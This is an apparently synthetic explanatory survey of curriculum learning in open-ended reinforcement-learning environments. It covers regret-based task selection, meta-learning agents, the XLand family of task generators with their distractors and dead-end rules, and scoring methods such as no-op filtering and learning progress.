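# Curriculum learning in open-ended environments: how the choice of training tasks shapes what agents learn

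## Tasks, levels and training distributions

In reinforcement learning, curriculum learning means choosing which tasks an agent trains on, and in what order, so that it learns faster or ends up able to do more. Researchers mostly study it in simulators, where a program can easily generate new mazes, terrains or games. Some of these simulators are open-ended, meaning roughly that they have too many possible tasks to exhaust. DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) reports in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* that XLand 2.0, a 3D world of movable objects and small rule-based games, has over 10^40 possible tasks. A training run can include only a tiny fraction of them, so a person or a procedure has to choose which ones the agent trains on.

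### Agents, returns and levels

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each time step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets a numerical reward, which is often zero. Its policy, π, is the rule (in practice a neural network) that turns observations into probabilities over actions. The return is the weighted sum of rewards over an attempt, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, usually a little below one, makes later rewards count for less. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return.

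Many algorithms also train a value estimate, a prediction of the return still to come from the present situation. Jiang (2023), in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, explains that it is mainly used as a baseline. Training makes an action more probable if it leads to more return than predicted, and less probable if it leads to less. When outcomes always match the prediction, the agent has almost nothing to learn from, which is much of the argument for using curricula.

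In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) gave an agent in a grid maze a reward of +1 for reaching the target, −0.04 for each time step and −0.001 for hitting a wall. Ignoring discounting and wall penalties, an agent that reaches the target in 10 steps gets a return of 1 − 10 × 0.04 = 0.60, and one that takes 20 steps gets 0.20.

The program behind such a maze has free parameters, written θ, such as the positions of the walls and the goal. A level is one concrete setting of all of them. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) compares an environment with unset parameters to a video game's level editor. In the maze used in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024), the level fixes the positions of the goal and the obstacles, while the rules of movement and the reward function are the same in every level. Even a 10 by 10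 grid in which each cell is open or blocked has 2^100 layouts, or about 10^30.

A task is a goal together with the environment and rules in which the agent must reach it. Jiang uses "level" and "task" as synonyms, which does no harm as long as only the layout varies. It does matter once the goals vary too. Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, draw instructions and levels separately, and an instruction to open a red door can then land in a level that has no doors. (They use "task" for the instruction alone.)

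### Why uniform sampling wastes experience

The training distribution is how likely the agent is to get each level during training. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard protocol for Procgen, a suite of procedurally generated video games. The agent trains on a fixed set of 200 levels, all equally likely, and is then tested on the full range of levels the game can generate.

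Domain randomisation is the simplest way to choose levels from a large space. It draws every level from one fixed distribution, often a uniform one, regardless of how the agent is doing. A curriculum is a training distribution that changes during training. The agent is then called the student, and the procedure that chooses its levels is called the teacher. A teacher can be a neural network or a sorting rule a few lines long.

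Domain randomisation is a serious baseline because it takes little compute and, as Jiang notes, has helped robot policies transfer from simulation to real machines. But Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) point out in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* that blocks placed uniformly at random seldom line up into walls, so an agent can train on random mazes for a long time and hardly ever meet anything maze-like. By a rough calculation, if every cell of the 10 by 10 grid has an even chance of being blocked, a given row forms a wall with exactly one gap about 1 percent of the time. Four given rows all do so in about one draw in 110 million.

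Level difficulty is the other part of the problem. Suppose a half-trained student attempts 1,000 uniformly drawn levels, with a limit of 50 steps on each. The split below is invented.

| Levels | What the student does | What training gets from them |
|---|---|---|
| 380 | Reaches the goal nearly every time | Return matches the value estimate; little changes |
| 550 | Never reaches the goal | Return is always −2.00; the value estimate soon predicts it |
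| 70 | Sometimes succeeds, sometimes fails | Successes beat the prediction, and training reinforces them |

If the attempts take about equally long, 93 percent of the student's experience comes from levels whose outcome is predictable. A teacher that filled half of training with levels of intermediate difficulty would supply 500 of them per 1,000 instead of 70, about seven times as many. A fixed list of levels would become outdated, though, because the student eventually masters those 70 and becomes able to solve some of the 550 that were too hard.

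This arithmetic somewhat overstates the teacher's advantage, since finding the 70 takes attempts too. Some practice on mastered levels is also useful because neural networks forget. But the scenario is plausible. The Adaptive Agents Team expected most randomly sampled XLand tasks to be too hard or too easy to help the agent. In experiments by Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, most random pairings of instruction and level were impossible, and an agent trained by domain randomisation solved almost none of the sampled problems. They chose that setting because it is hard, and they acknowledge that domain randomisation can succeed where most samples are solvable.

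A small result shows the same effect for task ordering. *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026) generated six environments of increasing complexity and trained agents on shorter and shorter versions of the sequence, dropping the easiest first. Agents that started from the first, second, third or fourth environment all reached 100 percent success on the hardest one, while the agent trained on only the two hardest reached 0 percent. The experiment covered a single family of environments, so the sharp drop between training on three environments and training on two is probably specific to that family.

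### Regret

A teacher needs some way to tell a useful level from a useless one, and the student's return alone won't do. A return of −2.00 may mean that the maze is hard, or that a wall seals off the goal. Regret separates these cases. It is the best return achievable on a level minus the return the student gets there:

Regret(π, θ) = J(π*, θ) − J(π, θ)

Here J(π, θ) is the expected return of policy π on level θ, and π* is the best policy for that particular level. With the maze rewards from above and the limit of 50 steps:

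| Level | Best return | Student's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room, goal 5 steps away | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Maze with a 10-step route; student takes 20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Maze with a 20-step route; student never arrives | 0.20 | −2.00 | 2.20 |
| Goal sealed off by walls | −2.00 | −2.00 | 0 |

Mastered and impossible levels both score zero, as they should when a teacher is choosing training levels. The maze in the third row is more awkward because it has by far the largest regret, yet the student may be nowhere near solving it. Regret measures how much the student could improve, but not how soon.

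Regret is also hard to compute in practice because the best achievable return is usually unknown. Working methods approximate it, and *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) shows that researchers are still looking for better approximations. Dennis and colleagues built regret into a contest in which a teacher seeks high-regret levels and a student tries to keep its worst-case regret low.

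### Learning within an episode

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent improves only when training changes the weights of its network. Memory-based meta-reinforcement learning adds another route. The agent's network carries a memory, such as the internal state of a recurrent network, and the agent attempts the same task several times in a row. One attempt is a trial, and the whole series is an episode. Between trials the simulator puts the agent back at the start of the same maze but leaves its memory alone; only when the episode ends and a new task arrives does the memory reset. (Usage varies. Duan and colleagues swap the two words, as does the overview *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025).)

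Because training maximises the return over the whole episode, an agent benefits from using an early trial to explore. Suppose it gets three trials in a maze whose goal it can't see from the start. Searching takes 30 steps, for a return of −0.20, and the direct route takes 10, for a return of 0.60. An agent that forgets everything between trials searches three times and totals −0.60, while one that remembers the route totals −0.20 + 0.60 + 0.60 = 1.00. Training therefore favours exploring first and then heading straight for the goal, without anyone having to program that strategy.

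*A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) describes meta-reinforcement learning as two nested loops. The slow outer loop changes the weights over many tasks, and the fast inner loop runs inside a single episode, with the weights frozen at test time. The survey's example is a robot chef that trains in many kitchens so that it can quickly find its way around a new one. Meta-training needs far more data than ordinary training, and the learned way of adapting may suit only tasks like those in training.

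The way an agent updates its memory can itself be a decent learning algorithm. In 2016, Duan and colleagues tested their agent on toy slot-machine problems, where it had to work out which of several arms pays best. With 5 arms and 10 pulls, it collected a total reward of 6.7 on average, against 6.6 for an approximation of the Gittins index, a classical strategy for such problems. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, it fell behind, collecting 438.9 against 463.7. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) traces the development from this work to the Adaptive Agent, the large transformer-based agent that DeepMind trained in XLand 2.0.

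For agents with memory, the word "generalisation" often covers two abilities that need to be separated. Zero-shot generalisation is how well the agent does on a new task with no earlier practice on it, which the Adaptive Agents Team measured by the score when the agent gets a single trial. Few-shot adaptation is how much the agent improves over further trials, which the team measured by the gain in last-trial score as the number of trials rises. Their agent improved with more trials on over 80 percent of its test tasks. An agent could easily have one ability without the other. For example, an agent that explores competently but has no memory between trials would get a decent score on its first trial and not improve on later ones.

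### How new is a new level?

A level can be new in a weak or a strong sense. If a student trained on 200 random mazes is tested on a 201st from the same generator, the layout is new but the kind of maze is familiar. A maze three times as wide as any in training is new in a stronger sense. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses "interpolation" for test settings within the training range and "extrapolation" for settings outside it. When levels have several parameters, a test can involve both, as in a maze of familiar width and unfamiliar density. Jiang argues that an agent can still succeed on larger or denser mazes, provided that observations, movement and rewards work as they did in training.

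Kirk and colleagues define the generalisation gap as the return on training levels minus the return on test levels. The gap is useful but easy to misread, since an agent that acts at random does poorly on both sets of levels and so has a gap of about zero.

The Adaptive Agents Team tested for both kinds of novelty. One test set contained 1,000 tasks drawn from the training distribution but kept out of training. Another contained hand-written tasks, 30 of them for a single agent. The agent adapted about as fast as human players on most of the hand-written tasks, but it failed one that people could solve, which required using one object as a tool to move another. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand, so the agent had little practice with them despite training on an enormous number of tasks.

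More recent work tests agents on whole families of tasks that were absent from training. *METTA* (2026) trains a memory-based agent on Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks. On the unseen families, the agent beat earlier methods by up to about 40 percent in success rate. This is good evidence that it can adapt beyond its training families, though the robot arm is the same in training and testing.

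### From hand-made orderings to open-ended training

Curriculum learning began in supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, and then moved to reinforcement learning. *An Optimization Framework for Task Sequencing in Curriculum Learning* (2019) describes the view of that period, in which intermediate tasks prepare the agent for a single final task, and automating the process means generating and ordering those tasks. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) adds a third part, which is transferring what the agent has learned in one task to the next.

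The simplest curricula need a person to decide what counts as difficult. In a maze, the distance to the goal is a fair measure. For a robot walking over terrain with slopes, gaps and stumps, the right order is much less clear, and Jiang uses that example to argue that ordering tasks by hand doesn't scale. Automatic teachers replaced human judgement with measurements of the student. Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning, from 2017, fits a line to the student's recent returns on each task and favours tasks where the line is steep. By 2019 there were versions for environments with continuous parameters, which have no list of separate tasks. These methods still assumed that the designer knew which tasks the student would eventually face.

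In 2020, Dennis and colleagues introduced unsupervised environment design (UED), which does not assume a designated target. The designer supplies only an environment with free parameters, and the teacher picks levels based on the student's current performance. For some years the teacher varied only the levels while the goal stayed fixed, but in 2025 Furelos-Blanco and colleagues let it vary both. *ActiveSaddler* (2026) applies automated curriculum learning outside simulated worlds, to agent harnesses (the software that surrounds a language model and lets it act).

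The lack of a known target distribution also makes the setting open-ended in one common sense. *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as open-ended when the set of possible environments is known during training but the distribution the agent will eventually face is unknown or doesn't exist.

Stricter definitions depend on an observer. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning Problems for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (2023) defines a process as open-ended if it never stops producing things that are new to the observer. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) also requires the products to be learnable, so that seeing more of the past helps the observer predict what comes next. This rules out a television showing static. Its exact pictures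 never repeat, but an observer who has learned that they are random has nothing more to learn from them.

Training simulators are called "open-ended" in a looser sense, meaning that their task space is too large to exhaust and keeps providing new challenges for the student. Size alone doesn't guarantee new challenges. Hughes and colleagues estimate that the Adaptive Agent showed little that was new after about a month of training, which they attribute to the limited size of its network and richness of its tasks.

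## Sequential tasks with distractor objects and dead ends

A simulator can make its tasks richer by varying what objects do as well as where they are. In a maze, the agent only has to find its way to the goal, but in XLand 2.0 it may also have to make the object it needs by combining others in the right order. Some combinations destroy the ingredients, and often the agent can learn which combinations work only by trying them.

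### How XLand 2.0 generates a task

The basic component is the production rule. When a rule's condition becomes true, the simulator removes the objects in the condition and adds the rule's outputs, if any. A condition is a single relation or its negation. For example, the relation can be that two objects are touching, that two objects are within a metre of each other, or that a player is holding an object. Objects come in four shapes and three colours.

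In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, the generator starts from the goal and follows five steps, illustrated here with a single invented example.

1. Sample a goal, which is one relation, possibly negated. In the example, the agent must hold a black cube, and the world contains no black cube at the start.
2. Draw a number from one to four and add that many production rules, which must fire in sequence to produce what the goal requires. Suppose there are two. A yellow sphere near a black pyramid turns into a purple cube and a yellow pyramid, and these two turn into the black cube when they touch.
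3. Place the starting objects in a generated 3D world. These are the inputs of the first rule (the yellow sphere and the black pyramid) and up to ten distractor objects, which appear neither in the goal nor in the chain of useful rules. The example gets a purple sphere and a black sphere.
4. Add dead-end rules. Their conditions can include distractors or useful objects, but their outputs are always distractors. In the example, the yellow sphere and the purple sphere turn into another black sphere when they come near each other.
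5. Hide parts of the rules from the agent, choosing at random what to hide and how.

An agent that carries the yellow sphere too close to the purple one loses its only yellow sphere. No rule creates another, so the agent can't obtain the black cube until the next trial. This can happen by accident if the agent walks past the purple sphere while carrying the yellow one.

Dead-end rules that consume only distractors are less harmful because they waste only a little of the agent's time. Some hand-written XLand tasks also contain several copies of each object, so the agent can make a mistake and still finish the task.

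The generator can hide information in three ways. It can hide a whole rule, so that the agent sees only that some rule exists. It can mask one object wherever that object occurs in the rules. Or it can mask the relation, so that the agent sees which two objects matter but not, for instance, whether they have to touch. The agent always receives an encoding of the goal. If every rule is visible, the agent can solve the example mostly by reading the rules and finding the objects, but if they are all hidden it has to experiment.

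A trial lasts 10 to 40 seconds, or 75 to 300 time steps, and the agent collects reward for as long as the goal holds. A quick solution therefore earns more reward than a slow one, and an early mistake that makes the goal unreachable leaves the agent with none. Before training, the team combined 500,000 games, each consisting of a goal and its rules, with 50,000 worlds to create a pool of 25 billion tasks. Random sampling produces some goals that learning cannot affect, such as keeping apart two objects that start far apart, and the teacher has to screen these out.

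### Two open-source versions

DeepMind has not released XLand 2.0, and other groups have built their own versions. *XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) moves the idea to a two-dimensional grid that runs at millions of steps per second on a single graphics processor. *Using Unity to Help Solve Reinforcement Learning* (Brennan, Williams and colleagues, 2024) presents OpenXLand, a 3D version built in the Unity game engine.

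The useful rules in XLand-MiniGrid form a tree instead of a chain. If the goal is to put a red circle next to a green circle, one rule may produce the red circle and another the green one, and each of those rules may need two inputs that further rules produce. The generator samples the rules level by level, starting at the goal, and places on the grid only the objects at the tips of the tree. A full tree has three levels of two, four and eight rules, for a total of 14. The hardest benchmark also allows four distractor rules, which brings the total to 18, the most in any of the published benchmarks. The generator also cuts off some branches at random, which makes many trees smaller and lopsided.

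Unlike a chain, a branching tree lets the agent make the two circles in either order. But the agent also has more to keep track of, because it may have to leave an intermediate product unused and undamaged while it works on the other branch.

Distractor rules in XLand-MiniGrid take their inputs from the main tree and never produce anything useful. Since each object in the tree exists only once, triggering one of these rules normally makes the trial unsolvable. Distractor objects are not used in any rule, whereas in XLand 2.0 they can be inputs to rules that lead to dead ends.

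OpenXLand builds its chain in the other direction. The generator starts with a set of objects, samples a rule, works out which objects would exist after it fires, and repeats. The last rule gives the reward. The generator then adds distractor rules that branch off the chain. In an example from Brennan and colleagues, the agent must bring an orange sphere into contact with a blue pyramid, which appears only when the sphere comes near a black rounded cube. If the sphere comes close to a grey pyramid, both vanish. At the start, the agent can see the grey pyramid but not the sphere.

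Brennan and colleagues point out that a distractor rule's effect depends on how far the agent has got. A rule that removes a key ingredient creates a dead end if it takes effect before the agent has used that ingredient, but is harmless afterwards. The number of distractor rules in a task is therefore only a rough guide to the risk of a dead end.

| | XLand 2.0 | XLand-MiniGrid | OpenXLand |
|---|---|---|---|
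| World | 3D, first-person view | 2D grid, partial view | 3D, first-person view |
| Useful rules | Chain of one to four | Tree of up to 14 | Chain of variable length |
| Starting point of the generator | The goal | The goal | The starting objects |
| Rules off the useful path | Yield only distractors | Consume objects from the tree | Branch off the chain; some are dead ends |
| What the agent is told about the rules | Random parts missing | Nothing, in the main experiments | Nothing |

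The versions also differ in what stays the same between trials. XLand 2.0 restores the same starting state, apart from the direction the agent faces, so an agent can reuse a remembered route. XLand-MiniGrid shuffles the objects' positions at every reset, so an agent can reuse what it has learned about the rules but not the objects' old locations.

### Why the designers added dead ends

Without dead ends, an agent could do well by bringing every object to every other object. Each rule it triggered would either advance the chain or do no harm, and given enough time it would produce the goal object. The Adaptive Agents Team added dead ends to discourage this strategy, and Nikulin and colleagues give the same reason for using them.

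Time limits discourage brute force to some extent. Nikulin and colleagues set theirs at three times the number of cells in the grid, or 507 steps on a 13 by 13 grid, so that an agent can't search everything again on every trial. Dead ends are a stronger deterrent because they can make indiscriminate triggering fail, not just slow it down.

A small calculation shows how much dead ends change the value of memory. Suppose a task has three stages, each with one useful rule and one dead end. The two look alike, so the agent chooses at random the first time it meets them. A wrong choice ruins the trial, and the world resets before the next one.

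An agent without memory has to guess right three times in a row, so it succeeds in (1/2)³ = 1/8 of trials, however many it gets. An agent that remembers dead ends never repeats a mistake, so it makes at most three wrong guesses, each of which uses up one trial. The probabilities of making zero, one, two and three wrong guesses are 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8. The agent's chance of having found the solution is therefore 1/8 by the first trial, 1/2 by the second, 7/8 by the third and 1 by the fourth. Once it has found the solution, it can repeat it in every later trial.

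| Trial | Success without memory | Success when the agent remembers dead ends | Success of either agent if wrong rules are harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 7/8 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 1 | 1 |
| Expected successes in four trials | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4 |

The last column assumes that the agent has time to try both rules at every stage. Memory then adds no successes, though it may save time. With dead ends, memory adds two successes per four-trial episode, and training will reinforce whatever produces them.

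The advantage of memory appears only when an agent has enough trials. With four stages and two dead ends at each, an agent without memory succeeds on average once in 81 trials, while one with perfect memory may need up to nine. Training episodes in XLand 2.0 have at most six trials.

The Adaptive Agents Team found that the Adaptive Agent's first-trial score was practically the same whether it had one trial or eight, although an agent with eight could be expected to accept a lower first score in order to explore. In the three-stage task, a good agent would behave this way, because trying to reach the goal is also the most informative experiment. The team says that trying for the goal from the first trial may be the best policy for XLand tasks in general. It also suggests that the agent may have been short-sighted because it learned from rewards in every trial and discounted later ones.

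### What distractors and dead ends each demand

Distractor objects mainly make the search longer. Suppose the rules are hidden and the first useful rule requires two particular objects to meet. If those are the only objects in the world, there is one pair to try. Adding ten distractors brings the total to 12 objects and 66 pairs, and an agent trying pairs in random order would need about 33 attempts on average, far too many for 40 seconds. If the rules are visible, the same distractors slow the agent down much less, because it can read which pair it needs.

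Distractors also supply irrelevant cues. An agent that has often found reward near black objects may approach one that has nothing to do with the present goal. The Adaptive Agent seems to have had a similar bias. Two of its test tasks share a world in which a yellow cube lies along the right-hand path and a black cube along the left. When the goal was the yellow cube, the agent tended to go to the black one, which was a dead end. The team couldn't tell whether the agent preferred black cubes or left turns. A demonstration by a person or an expert agent helped it overcome the bias.

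In tasks with dead ends, an agent has to be careful because some actions can't be undone before the next trial. It may get only one test of an ingredient per trial, so it benefits from planning its experiments. It also benefits from remembering what went wrong, but only if it can tell which event caused the failure. In one hand-written XLand task, a black sphere and a yellow cube destroy each other as soon as there is a clear line of sight between them, so the player has to get rid of the sphere before making the cube. The Adaptive Agents Team notes that even people find it hard to see what is going on.

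In XLand 2.0, a distractor can be one of the two objects that trigger a dead-end rule, so the agent sometimes has to keep away from an object that a grid-world agent could safely ignore.

### Behaviour on the hand-written tasks

The Adaptive Agents Team calls its hand-written single-agent tasks probe tasks. Most have many objects, complicated terrain and fully hidden rules. The most detailed account of behaviour is for a task called Wrong Pair Disappears, in which the player must hold a black cube that does not exist at the start. One hidden rule creates the cube, and another destroys the objects needed to make it. The world has one-way drops and limited visibility.

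With one or two trials, the agent tried different combinations and reached either the solution or the dead end. With more trials, it collected the right objects more directly and combined them sooner. By the last of eight trials, its reward was close to that of a version fine-tuned on the task. An agent that only had to choose between two rules would need at most two trials, so the later improvement must come largely from moving around the world more efficiently. The team saw the same pattern of experimenting, then refining, in many of the other probe tasks.

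Pyramid in a Haystack relies more on distractors for its difficulty. A yellow pyramid appears when the player finds and holds a purple cube, and the world also contains several distractor objects and distractor rules. The useful step is easy once the player knows it, but the player must first find it among many irrelevant actions. The paper plots the agent's scores on this task but closely analyses single-agent trajectories only for Wrong Pair Disappears, so it provides less evidence about how the agent handles distractors here.

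In Push, Don't Lift, two hidden rules destroy any object the player lifts, so the player has to push the cubes with its body. The vast majority of training tasks require lifting, and Brennan and colleagues take the experiment as a promising sign that the agent can learn outside its training domain. A second version adds a large number of distractor objects, which makes exploration much harder for a player that ignores the objects named in the goal. Comparing the two versions nearly isolates the effect of distractors at test time, but not during training, because the same trained agent plays both.

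Being cautious about lifting objects does not solve every task of this type. In Spacer Tool, the task from the previous section that requires using one object to move another, lifting or touching the two target objects destroys them. A successful human demonstration did not help the agent, and the version fine-tuned on the probe tasks also failed.

A group of four probe tasks better tests whether the agent has learned to experiment or has only picked up a habit. All four have the same world layout, the same goal and the same number of hidden rules, so a player can't tell them apart at the start. In one, the player has to trigger all three rules, while in another, two of the three are dead ends. An agent that triggers everything would solve the first and fail the second, and an agent that avoids unfamiliar combinations would fail both. To do well across the group, an agent has to find out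 which task it is in.

The agent's responses to demonstrations suggest how much it can remember. In the group's simplest task, which needs one rule, the agent explored different objects without a demonstration. After watching one, it triggered the right rule at once and got a perfect score. After a demonstration of the three-rule task, it tended to remember only some of the rules and went back to exploring. Yet it behaved optimally after a demonstration of Irreversible Production, which also needs three rules and contains several dead ends. The team attributes this to a convenient layout, with the objects for the last rule close together.

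Distractors can also interfere physically. In a task with eight objects on a small plateau, the agent knocked distractors out of place after a clean demonstration and then faced arrangements the demonstration had not covered.

### The XLand-MiniGrid baselines

Nikulin and colleagues tested a much smaller agent, a recurrent network trained with RL², the meta-learning method of Duan and colleagues. They used four benchmarks of a million tasks each, from trivial to high difficulty, on a 13 by 13 grid with four rooms. The agent had to discover the rules and the goal.

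| Benchmark | Depth of the rule tree | Distractor rules | Distractor objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Small | 1 | Up to 2 | 2 |
| Medium | 2 | Up to 3 | 2 |
| High | 3 | Up to 4 | 1 |

They trained on 10 billion time steps per benchmark and measured the return over 25 trials on each of 4,096 tasks. The results were far from optimal, especially at the 20th percentile. The agent reaches or beats the 20th-percentile score on 80 percent of tasks, so a few easy tasks can't inflate it. Even after one trillion steps, which took three days on eight A100 processors, the agent's performance on the hardest benchmark was still well short of optimal.

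These benchmarks can't show whether dead ends cause a drop in performance. Tree depth and the number of distractor rules rise together from one benchmark to the next, while the number of distractor objects falls, so any drop has at least two possible causes.

Two further experiments suggest that dead ends are only part of the problem. In one, Nikulin and colleagues trained an agent without some types of goal, then tested it on those types. A large generalisation gap appeared on every benchmark, including the trivial one, which has no production rules and therefore no dead ends. In the other, they gave an agent the rules and the goal and trained it on 65,536 tasks of medium difficulty. It learned to solve simple new tasks, but its 20th-percentile score on new tasks was close to zero. Carrying out a sequence of rules was therefore hard for this agent even when it had both the rules and the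 goal.

These 2023 results come from a simple network, and the designers meant them as a starting point for others. They are weak evidence about what current agents could do on the same tasks.

### When the task description leaves distractors out

Distractors can cause problems for the teacher as well as the student. Some teachers work from a formal description of the task. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues note growing interest in writing tasks in temporal logic or as finite-state machines, which are unambiguous and make progress easy to track. Such a description specifies what the agent has to achieve, but it may leave out everything else in the room, including the distractors.

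*Automaton-Guided Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shukla, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2023) studied this problem in a grid world where the agent must collect two trees and a rock and then craft a pogo stick at a table. The method takes a temporal-logic formula for the sub-goals and a list of the kinds of object in the environment, including how many of each there can be. It converts the formula into an automaton, a diagram whose paths show the possible orders of the sub-goals. It then uses the automaton and the list to generate practice tasks and arrange them into a curriculum. Generating the curriculum takes no training time.

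To choose a curriculum, the method measures how similar each practice task is to the final task. For each listed property, it divides the practice task's value by the final task's value, then averages the ratios. It does this separately for the starting state and the goal state.

A simplified final task might have six properties: a width, a height, some trees, some rocks, a crafting table and two distractor objects. A practice task is identical except that it has no distractors, so the similarity between the two starting states is 5/6. If the description omits distractors, the similarity over the remaining five properties is 1. The practice task then looks as hard as the final one, although the agent has no distractors to ignore in it.

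In the experiment, the environment could contain up to two distractor objects, which the agent could pick up as it did trees and rocks. They were in the list of objects but not in the formula. The new method learned a successful policy in fewer interactions than learning from scratch, two methods that used the automaton to shape the reward, and two general curriculum methods. Shukla and colleagues argue that a curriculum built from the formula alone would misjudge the difficulty of tasks with distractors.

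The argument is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly, because none of the baselines used such a curriculum. The two automaton baselines changed the reward but not the tasks. The scoring is also a problem, because it averages the increases in similarity from each task to the next, and most of these terms cancel. If the sequence ends in the final task, the score depends only on the similarity of the first task and the length of the sequence, so distractors in the intermediate tasks don't affect it. The distractors in the experiment were also harmless, so the study provides no evidence about dead ends.

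### The missing comparison

The most direct test of whether distractors and dead ends help would be to remove them from training and see what the agent can no longer do. The Adaptive Agents Team's listed experiments don't include this test. They vary the memory architecture, curriculum, network size, memory length and number of tasks. One experiment replaces the varied terrain with an empty room but keeps the same goals, rules and objects.

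A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that isolates the effect of distractor objects or of dead ends. The closest on distractors is *World-Gymnast* (Sharma, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which trained a robot-arm policy inside a video model that predicts what the camera will see. The researchers used an image editor to add irrelevant objects to some of the starting images, and report that training on these scenes contributed to better performance on a real robot. But the edited images also increased the number of training scenes, which may explain some of the benefit. The added objects were only visual clutter and could not trigger a rule that made the task impossible to complete.

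*Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) varied the number of distractors only at test time. Two robot policies picked up more wrong objects as the number of distractors increased. A third policy, which received the exact point of contact from the simulator, was unaffected. The main difficulty therefore seems to be identifying the right object rather than handling it. This fits the account of distractors as a search problem, but it doesn't show whether training with distractors helps.

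Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 maze agents in total, both with and without a distractor object. They measured which objects the agents went for in new mazes, which doesn't show how well an agent searches or experiments.

There is not even a near equivalent for dead ends, and the Adaptive Agent's behaviour has another possible explanation. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) reports that language-model agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning often settle into a fixed policy and explore poorly on new tasks, and it proposes meta-reinforcement learning as a remedy. If meta-reinforcement learning is enough to produce experimentation, the Adaptive Agent might have tried out combinations in Wrong Pair Disappears even if it had never met a dead end in training. For now, the claim that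 dead ends help is a design argument, supported only by the behaviour of agents that trained with them.

XLand-MiniGrid would be convenient for testing it, because its generator has separate settings for tree depth, distractor rules and distractor objects. Nikulin and colleagues' standard training runs also took three to five hours on a single processor. One could hold the depth fixed, train agents with and without each kind of distraction, and test all of them on tasks that contain both. If the designers are right, agents that never met a dead end in training should trigger rules freely and keep ruining their trials. If those agents still learn to avoid repeating a fatal mistake, that ability comes mostly from having repeated trials.

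## How a task is scored for its value to the learner

A teacher that selects tasks has to estimate the value of each one before the student trains on it. The teacher can rarely compute true regret, so researchers have built scores from data that training runs produce, such as success rates, prediction errors and records of where the student has been, though each of these substitutes is inaccurate for some kind of task.

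### Filters that compare the student with a simple policy

The simplest design accepts or rejects a task without ranking it. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) used such a filter in the first version of XLand. The agent and a control policy that acted at random each played every proposed task ten times. A task entered training only if the agent rarely scored high but usually beat the control policy by some margin, and if the control policy did badly.

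Each attempt lasted 900 steps and could earn up to 900 points. One of the paper's example settings requires the agent to beat the control policy by at least 2 points in all ten attempts. Another excludes any task on which the agent gets more than 450 points even once. Thresholds that help early in training can stall it later, so Stooke and colleagues trained a population of agents with different thresholds and replaced weaker agents with altered copies of stronger ones.

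For XLand 2.0, the Adaptive Agents Team replaced the random control policy with one that does nothing, a method called no-op filtering. The agent and the do-nothing policy each play ten one-trial episodes, and the task has to meet four conditions:

1. The do-nothing policy's best score is at most 1.1 times the trial's length.
2. The agent scores 40 percent of the trial's length or more in at most five episodes.
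3. At least one of the agent's scores is above the do-nothing policy's best, or at least three are below its worst, by 1 percent of the trial's length.
4. The agent's best and worst scores differ by at least 1 percent of the trial's length.

The first condition has no effect if a time step earns at most one point, as in the original XLand. The 2021 filter lacked the second half of the third condition, which admits tasks on which the agent does worse than the do-nothing policy. For example, if the goal is to keep apart two objects that start far apart, an agent that leaves them alone scores the same as the do-nothing policy, and the filter rejects the task. If the agent often carries one object to the other, the task can pass, and the agent can learn to stop doing so.

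Ten episodes give only a crude measure of ability. If every success clears the 40 percent mark and every failure scores zero, a task that the agent solves half the time fails the second condition in about 38 percent of evaluations. One that it solves once in 50 attempts passes only about 18 percent of the time. The filter also can't distinguish a solvable task that the agent has never solved from an impossible one, so it rejects both.

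Stooke and colleagues suggested using an earlier version of the agent as an alternative control policy. Comparing the two would show whether the agent had recently become better or worse at the task, which is close to what learning progress measures.

### Learning progress

Learning progress is how fast the student's performance on a task is changing. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) defines it by looking ahead:

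LP(m, πᵢ, n) = P(m; πᵢ₊ₙ) − P(m; πᵢ)

Here P(m; πᵢ) is the performance of the current policy on task m, and πᵢ₊ₙ is the policy after n more curriculum decisions. Ideally, a teacher would have this quantity for every task, because the curriculum is meant to raise performance across all of them, weighted by importance. But πᵢ₊ₙ doesn't exist yet, so practical scores measure recent change instead, on the assumption that it will continue.

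*Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) scores a goal by how much the student's performance on it has changed over a recent window of training, |d(g; π_τ) − d(g; π_τ−Δτ)|, where d is performance on goal g, τ is the current training time and Δτ is the length of the window. Because the score uses the absolute value, a goal also scores highly when performance on it is falling, so the student returns to goals it is forgetting. For agents with memory, the paper suggests measuring performance after the agent has had time to adapt, but leaves this for future work.

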